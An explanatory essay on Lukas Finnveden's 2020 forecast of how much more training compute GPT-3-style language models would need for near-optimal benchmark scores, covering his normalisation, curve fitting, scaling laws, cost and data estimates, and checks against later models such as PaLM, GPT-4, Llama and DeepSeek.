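# Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-3's benchmark scores

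## GPT-3's benchmark scores and the question Finnveden asked

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* forecasts how fast language models would improve on standard tests if developers kept scaling them up. Finnveden posted it in December 2020 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for discussing the prospects and risks of advanced AI. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. The company OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in May of that year. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any comparable predecessor, and "GPT-N" refers to the larger models that might follow it.

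A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Finnveden wanted to know how much more scaling models like GPT-3 would need to reach the top of their benchmarks, and what that would imply about the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes society as a whole). The answer to the second question depends on how one expects the change to happen. If it takes a single system more intelligent than people across a vast range of domains, benchmark scores matter as a clue to how far off that system is. If AI takes over work one task at a time, we need to know which jobs a scaled-up GPT-3 could do.

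Finnveden estimated that "near-optimal performance", meaning scores close to the maximum across the benchmarks, would require at least three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more training compute than GPT-3, and that five or six would more likely than not be enough. He expected a model at that level to automate many specific tasks, such as customer service, but probably not most of the economy, and he did not equate it with human-level AI.

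### Eight models and 300 billion tokens

The forecast is based on test results from a single paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented GPT-3 and seven smaller models of the same general design. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The smallest model has 125 million parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, 1,400 times as many.

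Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about 1.4 tokens. OpenAI trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, or over 200 billion words, mostly from a filtered crawl of the web. This was more text than was efficient for the small models, so Finnveden did not simply plot scores against size.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, one pass over the data takes 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The factor is six because, for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.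 The smallest model needed about 2 × 10²⁰.

The models are trained to predict the next token, and their loss (in full, cross-entropy loss) measures how badly they do this on text held back from training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-nine chance would have a loss of 2.2, which is about the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The reducible loss is the part that better models can still remove.

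A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, tokens or compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published a set in January 2020 (the "Kaplan laws" from here on). Brown and colleagues found that the trend in compute held for two further orders of magnitude with only small deviations. But no scaling law converted loss into a benchmark score, such as the share of trivia questions that a model with a loss of 2.0 would get right. Finnveden had to look for that relation in the eight models' test scores.

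### What the tests ask

Brown and colleagues tested the models in three ways, and Finnveden's forecast uses the results of the one they called few-shot. In this setting, the prompt contains solved examples, sometimes with a description of the task, followed by the question to answer. There were usually between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that the models could take in at once. Few-shot testing leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, the more common method at the time, trains a model further on thousands of examples of one task. A fine-tuned model can pick up accidental quirks of its dataset.

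Finnveden sorted the tests into eleven categories, following the groups in the paper. The counts and scores below come from Brown and colleagues. The translation scores use BLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one. Most of the other scores are percentages of correct answers, but several reading tests give partial credit for overlapping words.

| Category | Tests | What the model has to do | GPT-3's few-shot scores |
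|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6 | Translate between English and French, German or Romanian | 21.0 to 40.6 BLEU |
| Question answering | 3 | Answer factual questions without looking anything up | 29.9 to 71.2 |
| Cloze and completion | 3 | Supply the last word of a passage or pick its proper ending | 79.3 to 87.7 |
| Winograd | 2 | Work out whom or what a pronoun refers to | 77.7 to 88.6 |
| Common sense reasoning | 4 | Answer questions on everyday physics and school science | 51.5 to 82.8 |
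| Reading comprehension | 6 | Answer questions about a passage in the prompt | 36.5 to 85.0 |
| SuperGLUE | 8 | Complete a standard suite of mixed language tests | 71.8 on average |
| ANLI | 3 | Judge whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither | 34.0 to 40.2 |
| Arithmetic | 10 | Add, subtract and multiply small numbers | 9.3 to 100 |
| Word scrambling | 5 | Restore a word whose letters someone has shuffled or padded | 0.4 to 67.2 |
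| SAT analogies | 1 | Find the pair of words related in the same way as a given pair | 65.2 |

The questions vary in kind. One from the trivia set asks for the title of a 1961 commando film inspired by an Allied campaign in the Aegean (*The Guns of Navarone*), and answering it depends on whether the model has stored that fact. A Winograd-style puzzle doesn't depend on stored facts like this. In one, Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time before school, and the model has to work out who "he" is. Readers can easily tell that it's Robert, but grammar alone doesn't settle it.

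Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI) differs from the other benchmarks because of how its makers built it. In each of three rounds, they trained a model on all the questions from earlier rounds, then paid people to write new questions that would fool it. A typical question pairs a paragraph defining melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand fighting, as opposed to ranged weapons, with the claim that they are good for both kinds of fighting. The correct answer is that the paragraph contradicts the claim. Finnveden had not expected GPT-like models to do so badly on ANLI, and attributed their poor performance to the adversarial procedure.

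For multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues computed the probability the model assigned to each possible answer and counted the most probable one as its choice. A model with no ability at the task would therefore still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by chance. On arithmetic, the model had to write the exact number, so a model with no ability would score about zero.

The data has a modest flaw. OpenAI tried to remove the test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers rescored the models on only the questions with no detected overlap, and most results barely changed. They flagged the results on two tests. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical problems, the clean score was 3 points lower. In the older of the two Winograd sets, 132 of the 273 puzzles appeared in the training data,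 though in a different format, and the score fell by 2.6%. These changes are too small to matter for a forecast made in factors of ten.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Raw scores from such different tests aren't comparable. The table below uses data from Brown and colleagues to show the few-shot accuracy, in percent, of all eight models on four of the tests. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best of four endings to a story or a set of instructions.

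| Parameters | Training FLOP | HellaSwag | SAT analogies | ANLI, round 3 | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 25 | 20 | 33 | 0 |
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 33.5 | 30.5 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 43.1 | 40.4 | 34.4 | 0.5 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 51.3 | 42.8 | 35.1 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 54.9 | 40.6 | 36.0 | 0.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 62.9 | 48.4 | 32.7 | 0.8 |
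| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 67.3 | 51.9 | 33.9 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 71.3 | 53.5 | 34.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 79.3 | 65.2 | 40.2 | 80.4 |

A score of 35% is close to worthless on ANLI and a real achievement on addition. Finnveden corrected for this by rescaling every score so that guessing comes out as 0 and the best possible result as 1:

normalised score = (score − random score) / (maximum score − random score)

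On a four-choice test, guessing would score 25%, so a model that scores 79% has gained 54 of the 75 points available above guessing, or 0.72. This is roughly GPT-3's result on HellaSwag. The random score is what a model would get by guessing or by always giving the most common answer, whichever applies. If "yes" is right for 60% of the questions in a yes-or-no test, the random score is 60%.

The floor is easy to work out, but the ceiling is a guess, because ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys can keep even a perfect reader below 100%. When Finnveden had a figure for human performance, he set the ceiling about 5% above it. On HellaSwag, where people score 95.6%, this comes to practically 100%. The rule only makes sense if the people tested did nearly as well as anyone could. But on the SAT analogies, Brown and colleagues report an average of 57% for college applicants, and a ceiling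 5% above that would be below GPT-3's own score.

For translation, Finnveden found no good data and "somewhat arbitrarily" set the maximum at 55 BLEU, about nine points above the best score by any system in the GPT-3 paper. With this maximum, GPT-3's French-to-English score of 39.2 becomes 0.71. It would be 0.78 with a maximum of 50 and 0.65 with a maximum of 60.

ANLI shows how much the choice of maximum score can matter. Brown and colleagues point out that GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best existing system on the third round, but that system scored only 48.3%. Measured against a maximum of 100%, GPT-3 closed about a tenth of the gap. Finnveden was forecasting when models would get close to a normalised score of 1, so an error in the maximum score directly affects the forecast. He called the normalisation "quite rough" at the time. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N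 performance"* (Finnveden, 2022), a follow-up that added a large Google model to the graph, again listed the maximum scores among the hunches it relied on.

He then had to combine the tests. OpenAI's summary graph gave 42 benchmarks equal weight, and its few-shot line bends sharply upwards at the largest model. Finnveden traced this bend, which could be read as a sign that scaling had begun to bring faster improvement, to the large share of arithmetic tests in the average. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, against a mean of about 4.5 per category, and it was where GPT-3's scores jumped. In the published results, average accuracy on the ten arithmetic tests rises from 14% at 13 billion parameters to 50% at 175 billion. That rise adds more than eight points to an average of 42 equally weighted benchmarks, but about three if arithmetic counts as one category among eleven.

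So Finnveden averaged within each category first and then across the categories, which removed most of the bend. This gives some thin evidence a lot of weight. SuperGLUE, with its eight tests, counts as much as the SAT analogies, a single unusual test of 374 questions. With so few questions, luck can easily move a score by two or three points, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model did worse on the analogies than the model half its size. Finnveden acknowledged the problem with SuperGLUE's weight in the original post and in 2022 called the weighting "totally arbitrary". Weighting by category still seems the better choice, because the ten arithmetic tests are close variants of one another and a forecast about language models in general shouldn't depend heavily on long addition.

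Finnveden found most categories surprisingly similar on the common scale. Their scores rose in fairly straight lines against the logarithm of the loss, at similar rates and between similar end points. He attributed this partly to selection, since researchers pick tests that are neither trivial nor impossible for current models. ANLI, arithmetic and word scrambling were exceptions, staying flat for most of the range and starting to climb only late. Finnveden considered arithmetic and scrambling narrow tasks that are easy for any model that has learned the trick to them. Brown and colleagues mention a more mundane obstacle for scrambling, which is that the models receive tokens averaging about 0.7 of a word instead of letters, and have to break these up before they can rearrange anything. Nobody can tell from these eight models how sudden the climb in arithmetic was, because OpenAI trained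 none between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

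## From benchmark scores to training compute

Finnveden first fitted the normalised scores to the models' prediction loss, then used a scaling law to work out how much compute a lower loss would take.

### Loss on the horizontal axis

Brown and colleagues had plotted their scores against model size. Extending those lines would understate the gain from scaling, because all eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a developer has to choose between a bigger model and more data. By the scaling law that Finnveden used, the most efficient amount of data for the 125-million-parameter model is about 1.5 billion tokens, and OpenAI used 200 times as much. For GPT-3 the efficient amount is about 310 billion, almost exactly what OpenAI used. The small models therefore scored better than efficiently trained models of their size would have, so a line fitted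 to size would start too high and rise too slowly.

Plotting against loss avoids this problem, because loss reflects both model size and data. Training a small model on more text lowers its loss, which moves it along the axis. Finnveden read the losses off a graph in the GPT-3 paper and plotted the scores against their logarithm. In the Kaplan laws, multiplying compute by ten lowers the loss by a constant percentage, so equal steps in log-loss correspond to equal multiples of compute. The loss axis can therefore be relabelled with compute.

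### Straight lines and sigmoids

Finnveden expected each score to follow some kind of S-curve. A model starts at the level of guessing, improves quickly as it picks up useful rules of thumb, and improves more slowly as it nears the ceiling. But with noisy data, it is hard to tell where the curve will bend without many points beyond the bend, which he didn't have. He therefore fitted both straight lines and sigmoids, which run from 0 to 1 and are steepest halfway up.

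Finnveden preferred the sigmoids as a median guess. He thought the straight lines might be decent predictions up to 90% but would be too optimistic above that, because progress would probably slow before then. He thought the sigmoids were more likely to be too pessimistic, because the scores so far looked straight and might stay that way until 80 or 90%, whereas a sigmoid bends soon after the halfway mark. He called this "really just speculation".

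Near the top of a sigmoid, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining error, which makes the error a power law in compute. Finnveden noted that this fits some evidence on how errors usually shrink. It also means that the last few points take a lot of compute. Each tenfold increase multiplies the ratio of score to remaining error by the same factor. That ratio rises from 1 to 9 as the score goes from 0.5 to 0.9, and from 9 to 99 as the score goes from 0.9 to 0.99, so the second gain takes slightly more tenfold increases than the first. Finnveden set no exact threshold for "near-optimal", and the choice of threshold could change the forecast a lot.

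### Steady gains and late jumps

In most categories the gains were steady, and GPT-3 scored about as well as the trend in the smaller models predicted. Finnveden took this as evidence that scaling alone was unlikely to bring a sudden jump across a wide range of tasks or to suddenly stop working. A sudden increase in spending could still produce a sudden improvement, and he thought GPT-3 was arguably an example.

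Finnveden did not fit straight lines to arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI, the three benchmarks whose scores rose late, but he kept them in the average. He fitted sigmoids to arithmetic and word scrambling, but no separate curve to ANLI.

If arithmetic scores can jump, a more important ability might too. How worrying that is depends on the cause. Finnveden attributed the jumps to the narrowness of the tasks, and accepted that further scaling might surprise us if important future tasks were similarly narrow. The essayist Gwern Branwen, commenting on the post, instead attributed the jumps in both arithmetic and word scrambling to the way text is split into tokens. On this account, the model has to memorise which digits or letters enough of the tokens contain, after which the task is easy. Branwen predicted that splitting numbers into single digits would give much smoother curves and let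 far smaller models match GPT-3. If Branwen is right, the jumps are mostly a product of the input format and are weak evidence about whether other abilities will improve suddenly.

### Two scaling laws in conflict

To turn loss into compute, Finnveden could choose between two laws from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The compute law gives the lowest loss that a budget can buy when data is unlimited. Under this law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data. The data law gives the loss of a model with N parameters that has trained on D tokens until it stops improving:

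L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, so enlarging only the model or only the data brings diminishing returns.

The two laws contradict each other at large scales. The compute law predicts ever lower losses with little extra data, while the data law implies that no model, however large, could reach those losses on so little text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the conflict begins at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Finnveden described the same conflict in terms of compute. A model has to read each token at least once, so training under the data law takes at least 6ND compute. Beyond roughly a trillion parameters, this minimum is more than the compute law says is needed.

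The best explanation Finnveden knew of was that larger models learn more from each reading and so need fewer passes over the data. The compute law projects this improvement indefinitely, but it has to end once a single pass is enough, since a model can't learn from text it hasn't read. After that, the data law with one pass should predict better, and he based his forecast on it.

The one-pass formula underestimates training compute for smaller models. OpenAI used about six times as much compute to train GPT-3 as the formula predicts for GPT-3's loss. Finnveden thought his estimates were unlikely to be too low by more than this factor, even if larger models took a surprisingly long time to reach the one-pass stage. Another set of constants from the same paper makes the results two to five times larger. He treated this difference as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

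Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured, more boldly, that the collision might mark the point where models have extracted all the reliable information in text, with a loss of roughly 1.7 that no model could improve on. Finnveden's formula has no such floor (the Chinchilla law of 2022 does). Its loss falls towards zero as N and D grow, which can't be literally true of human writing. He expected benchmark scores to keep rising with compute about as before even if the loss levelled off. On that view, the very low losses in his extrapolation are best read as labels for amounts of compute. But if the conjecture is right and models at that point have nothing left to learn from text, it is hard to see why their scores would keep rising.

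### What a given loss costs

For any target loss, the cheapest combination of size and data is the one where the second term in the brackets is 0.74 times the first. Solving for N and D gives the formulas in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*:

N ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2

D ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71

FLOP = 6ND

A loss of 1.2 raised to the power 13.2 is 11.1, so the model needs about 12 trillion parameters. The same loss raised to the power 9.71 is 5.9, so the model needs about 7 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Finnveden assumed that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which makes the cost about $2 billion. He took the price from a draft report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and doubled the FLOP per dollar, because he thought models of GPT-3's type used their hardware efficiently.

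The same calculation for other losses gives these figures:

| Loss | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3's compute | Cost at Finnveden's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 50 | $64 million |
| 1.2 | 12 trillion | 7 trillion | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,700 | $2 billion |
| 1.0 | 135 trillion | 42 trillion | 3 × 10²⁸ | 110,000 | $140 billion |
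| 0.9 | 540 trillion | 120 trillion | 4 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 million | $1.6 trillion |

GPT-3's loss is roughly 1.8 on this scale. Cutting the loss by a tenth takes eleven times the compute, because the two exponents add up to about 23.

Finnveden forecast that near-optimal performance would require at least about three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, costing around $1 billion. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, but thought that another hundredfold increase might be enough. If developers simply kept scaling these models, he thought they would more likely than not reach near-optimal performance after an increase of five to six orders of magnitude, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices.

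No AI company could have paid the higher sums. By his figures, $1 billion was close to DeepMind's yearly spending, while Google spent about $30 billion a year on all its research and development and held about $130 billion in cash. But he expected costs to fall as methods and hardware improved. Weighing better software against possible bottlenecks such as data, he lowered his estimate for scaling up by five to six orders of magnitude to $10–100 billion, about a tenth of the original figure. He expected cheaper hardware to reduce this to $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

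The software part of this reduction was cautious, since he would not have been surprised if designs or training methods became ten to a hundred times more efficient within five years. The hardware part required prices to fall tenfold in five to ten years. Cotra's best guess was that they would fall tenfold every eight or nine years. They had fallen tenfold every three or four years over the previous 40 to 50 years, but only once in the most recent twelve years.

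Larger models also cost more to use. OpenAI charged one cent for about 250 tokens of GPT-3's output. If the price rose in proportion to size, a model about 180 times larger, with about 31 trillion parameters, would cost one cent per word. A person who earns $10 an hour and writes 15 words a minute costs about the same. The 135-trillion-parameter model in the table would cost about four cents per word. Finnveden expected hardware and software progress to cut that price at least tenfold, to below a cent.

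### The supply of text

The forecast also requires far more text than GPT-3 was trained on. According to the GPT-3 paper, Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, contained a little over a trillion tokens. Reaching a loss of 1.2 would take about seven times that amount.

Finnveden considered several other sources of data. Other languages would only about double the supply. Search companies' indexes might hold 10 to 100 times more words than Common Crawl, though probably of lower quality. Google had scanned over 40 million books, which at 90,000 words each would come to about 4 trillion words of good text. Transcribed speech from YouTube would add about a trillion words. Training on the video itself could add far more data, but with much less information per byte. Some companies could also use private emails and documents.

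Finnveden found no decisive argument that data wouldn't become a bottleneck. He thought that with enough economic interest, developers could get at least ten times as much data as Common Crawl provides. Beyond that, he would have been surprised if useful data ran out completely, but not shocked if poorer sources made training up to ten times more expensive.

That is enough for the lower end of his forecast but not for the rest. By his own formulas, using five to six orders of magnitude more compute requires roughly 40 to 110 trillion tokens, far more than ten times Common Crawl. Most of the range he considered likely therefore depends on the less certain sources.

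In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that text helps a model less each time it is repeated in training, and that the benefit runs out sooner for larger models. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on repeated and paraphrased text and measured how much each reused token helped compared with a fresh one. Extending their fit to larger sizes, they recommend about four passes only for models of around 3 billion parameters with a moderate amount of data, and fewer for larger models. Finnveden's models have trillions of parameters, so applying this result to them is a long extrapolation from small experiments, but it supports his decision to count on a single pass.

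### Loss as a predictor of scores

All of this depends on loss being a good proxy for benchmark performance, an assumption Finnveden called crucial. The method would fail if small models trained on a lot of text scored systematically better or worse than large models that reached the same loss with little text. His data are vulnerable to this because the smallest model was trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter and GPT-3 on fewer than two. If the heavily trained small models scored worse than expected from their loss, the fitted curves would be too steep and the forecast too optimistic. Finnveden was comfortable with the assumption and hoped that small deviations on individual benchmarks would average out.

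Finnveden had some support for it in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues had tested their models on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, and found that the loss on these depended almost entirely on the loss on the kind of text used in training, however long the model had trained. But this finding only relates one loss to another, and they left open whether a lower loss would also mean better results on language tasks.

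Qin and colleagues ran a more direct test. They varied model size and the amount of data separately and averaged accuracy over five tests, including HellaSwag. When average accuracy was plotted against loss, the runs fell onto a single curve. Finnveden needed the same to be true of his averages, although the largest of these models is almost 300 times smaller than GPT-3.

Scores on single benchmarks are less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. The result can also depend on the experimental set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an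 irregular one in another's.

Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if a simple transformation of the loss turned its scores into a straight line. A task that followed a perfect sigmoid would therefore count as irregular, so the 39% isn't a success rate for Finnveden's method. They excluded sigmoids because such curves are hard to extrapolate, as Finnveden had also said. Still, anyone who used his graph to predict when models would master a particular test should expect to be wrong often.

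*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that several studies have found averages over tasks more predictable than accuracy on many individual tasks. Averaging removes noise, but it doesn't help with tasks on which models don't improve at all. A few such tasks hardly matter in the middle of the range, but an average can approach 1 only if nearly every benchmark in it does. Such tasks therefore cast more doubt on the end point of Finnveden's curves than on their slope.

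The assumption also requires the training data to stay the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 snapshots of models during training. Model size and training settings barely affected the relation between loss on general text and loss on test questions, and even quite different network designs affected it only a little. Changing the training data shifted it substantially. For example, two 417-million-parameter models of the same design, trained on different web collections, both had an average loss of 3.58 on general text, but their average losses on the test questions were 4.04 and 4.78.

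These losses are measured on the correct answers, and they can improve smoothly while accuracy stays at the level of guessing. That helps explain how this result is compatible with the 39%. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) accept both in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They argue that models with the same loss and the same training data have the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be.

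The eight GPT-3 models all learned from the same mixture of text, so Finnveden's fits meet this condition. A model trained with thousands of times more compute might not meet it. Adding the books, videos and private documents that he suggested as sources beyond Common Crawl would change the mixture and therefore the relation between loss and scores, and the eight models don't show how large that change would be.

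## How the curves compare with later models

Finnveden checked his curves against new models in April 2022 and again in May 2023. Both times the average score was close to the trend.

### PaLM on the original curves

Google's PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times as much as GPT-3, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Google did not report PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and data using the Kaplan laws. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* he added PaLM's scores to his earlier graph without refitting the sigmoids, so PaLM was a fair test of the forecast.

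Later models' scores on common sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on trend, as was the average. SuperGLUE scores were above trend, while scores on cloze and completion, Winograd, and question answering were below. ANLI scores improved a lot, which did not surprise Finnveden, since GPT-3 had only just begun to climb the S-curve on that benchmark.

Finnveden thought PaLM's result was slightly worse than it looked. The curves describe models built with the methods of 2020, and PaLM came two years later with improvements that its developers described. Those improvements should have put it above the curves, so only matching them arguably leaves it a little below trend. PaLM also tests only a small part of the forecast, because it used less than one order of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and the forecast covers five or six.

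### The Chinchilla law

A week before Finnveden's update, DeepMind had published a new scaling law, named after its model Chinchilla. Chinchilla used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. The law gives the reducible loss as

reducible loss = 406.4 · N^−0.34 + 410.7 · D^−0.28

The formula's first term is the loss due to limited model size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. Their sum, the reducible loss, is 0.30 for Gopher, 0.25 for Chinchilla and 0.23 for PaLM. The data term accounts for 0.19 of PaLM's total, so PaLM was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. By the same formula, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens would reach PaLM's loss with little more than a quarter of the compute.

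This is why the new law predicts faster progress even with no new test results. Each model's scores stay the same, but reaching a given level of performance takes less compute.

The Chinchilla paper implied that the same performance would take less compute than previously thought, but it was harder to work out how much less. One commenter superimposed graphs from the paper and estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously taken 10²⁷. Finnveden objected that he had already assumed faster growth in data than the Kaplan compute law implied, so his forecast already included part of the correction. The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws also use different scales for loss, and on Chinchilla's, total loss cannot fall below 1.69.

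In May 2023 he got around this by converting through parameters and tokens. For each GPT-3 model, he used the Kaplan laws to calculate the combination of size and data that would reach its loss with the least compute, then put those two numbers into the Chinchilla formula. He didn't use the models' actual sizes and their 300 billion tokens because he suspected that OpenAI's training settings had kept the small models from making full use of so much text. The two methods differ by a factor of about four in compute for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3. His method assumes that OpenAI and DeepMind were about equally good at training models when they followed the Kaplan recommendations.

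### PaLM-2 and GPT-4

The same update added two models whose developers had kept their size secret. For PaLM-2, Finnveden used leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which imply 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Allowing for an inefficient split between size and data, and for better methods, he thought this was equivalent to between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of efficient training. Google had published only one-shot scores, with a single solved example in the prompt, so he redrew the graph with one-shot scores for the older models too.

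PaLM-2's scores followed much the same pattern across categories as PaLM's. Its average was slightly above trend if the lower compute figure is right and slightly below if the higher one is. Because its compute is so uncertain, the comparison could only have revealed a large error in the curves.

OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks Finnveden had used. For the model's training compute, he used an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the research group Epoch. GPT-4 scored above the trend on ARC, a set of school science questions, and below it on WinoGrande (the newer and larger of the two Winograd tests) and DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. Its HellaSwag score and its average were on trend. Finnveden had expected better methods and fine-tuning to lift GPT-4 above the curve, so he again acknowledged that it might be slightly below trend after accounting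 for these improvements. He called this a very noisy extrapolation from four almost saturated benchmarks.

One reader took the GPT-4 graph to mean that a score of 95% was less than two orders of magnitude of compute away. Finnveden preferred the graph with only GPT-3 and PaLM, which suggested to him that 90% was about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three. It isn't clear where he was counting from. The two scores would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP if he started from PaLM's compute, or 2 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁸ if he started from GPT-4's.

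### Sigmoids and broken power laws

Ethan Caballero, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, objected to the choice of curve. He commented that sigmoids do not extrapolate neural networks' performance accurately and recommended a formula from his own work. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed the idea from astrophysics. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A broken power law consists of several such lines joined by smooth bends:

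y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute. The constant a is the limit that y approaches. The constant b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets the slope of the first segment. Each break i has a position dᵢ, a sharpness fᵢ and a change of slope cᵢ. With no breaks, the formula reduces to a power law plus a constant.

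Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to small-scale results and tested its predictions at larger scales against those of four older formulas. It extrapolated best on 75% of the language tasks and 69% of the image classification tasks. One of the older formulas is closely related to Finnveden's curve, since it becomes a sigmoid in log-compute when one of its constants equals 1. That formula extrapolated best on none of the language tasks and 14% of the image tasks. This is evidence against sigmoids, but it isn't decisive, because a more flexible version of a curve can extrapolate worse than a simpler one.

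Finnveden replied that the method, as he understood it, came close to drawing a line through the last few points, and that his points were too noisy for that. He suggested treating the upper half of the curve as a separate power law and fitting it only to scores above about 50%. The disagreement would then be about whether how fast models rise above chance helps predict how fast they approach the maximum. A sigmoid assumes the two speeds are the same because it is symmetrical, whereas a broken power law lets them differ. Finnveden found it plausible that the lower half was uninformative. Caballero answered by pointing to the paper's instructions for fitting the curve.

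I find Finnveden's worry about the data convincing.

A curve with a single break has six constants to estimate, while Finnveden's sigmoids have two, and he had results from only nine models to fit. The paper's longest extrapolations reach a little over one order of magnitude beyond the fitted data, far less than he needed. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods, including broken power laws, produce a single best curve, and proposes a Bayesian alternative. For a forecast as long as Finnveden's, a range of plausible curves would be more useful than a better single curve.

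### Base models since 2024

The series *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* ends with the May 2023 update, so Finnveden has not fitted curves to anything newer. Some developers still publish comparable scores for their base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. In the table below, the compute of Meta's largest Llama model comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the scores of that model and DeepSeek-V3 come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The data on newer models by the Chinese company DeepSeek come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The number of solved examples in the prompt is in brackets.

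| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Training FLOP | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | DROP | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 79.3 | 77.7 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89.2 (10) | 85.2 (5) | 86.0 (3) | 82.7 (5) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 88.9 (10) | 84.9 (5) | 89.0 (3) | 82.9 (5) |
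| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 85.7 (0) | 79.5 (0) | 88.6 (1) | 82.8 (5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 88.0 (0) | 81.5 (0) | 88.7 (1) | 85.6 (5) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 87.2 (0) | – | 87.9 (1) | – |

The DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Their compute figures are 6ND estimates that count only the parameters in use.

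With the ceiling at 100%, Llama's normalised scores are 0.86 on HellaSwag, 0.70 on WinoGrande, 0.86 on DROP and 0.83 on TriviaQA. If Finnveden's starting point was PaLM, Llama used more compute than he expected a score of 90% to require, but it scores below that on all four tests. If his starting point was GPT-4, Llama used about a fifth of the necessary compute, so his remark remains untested.

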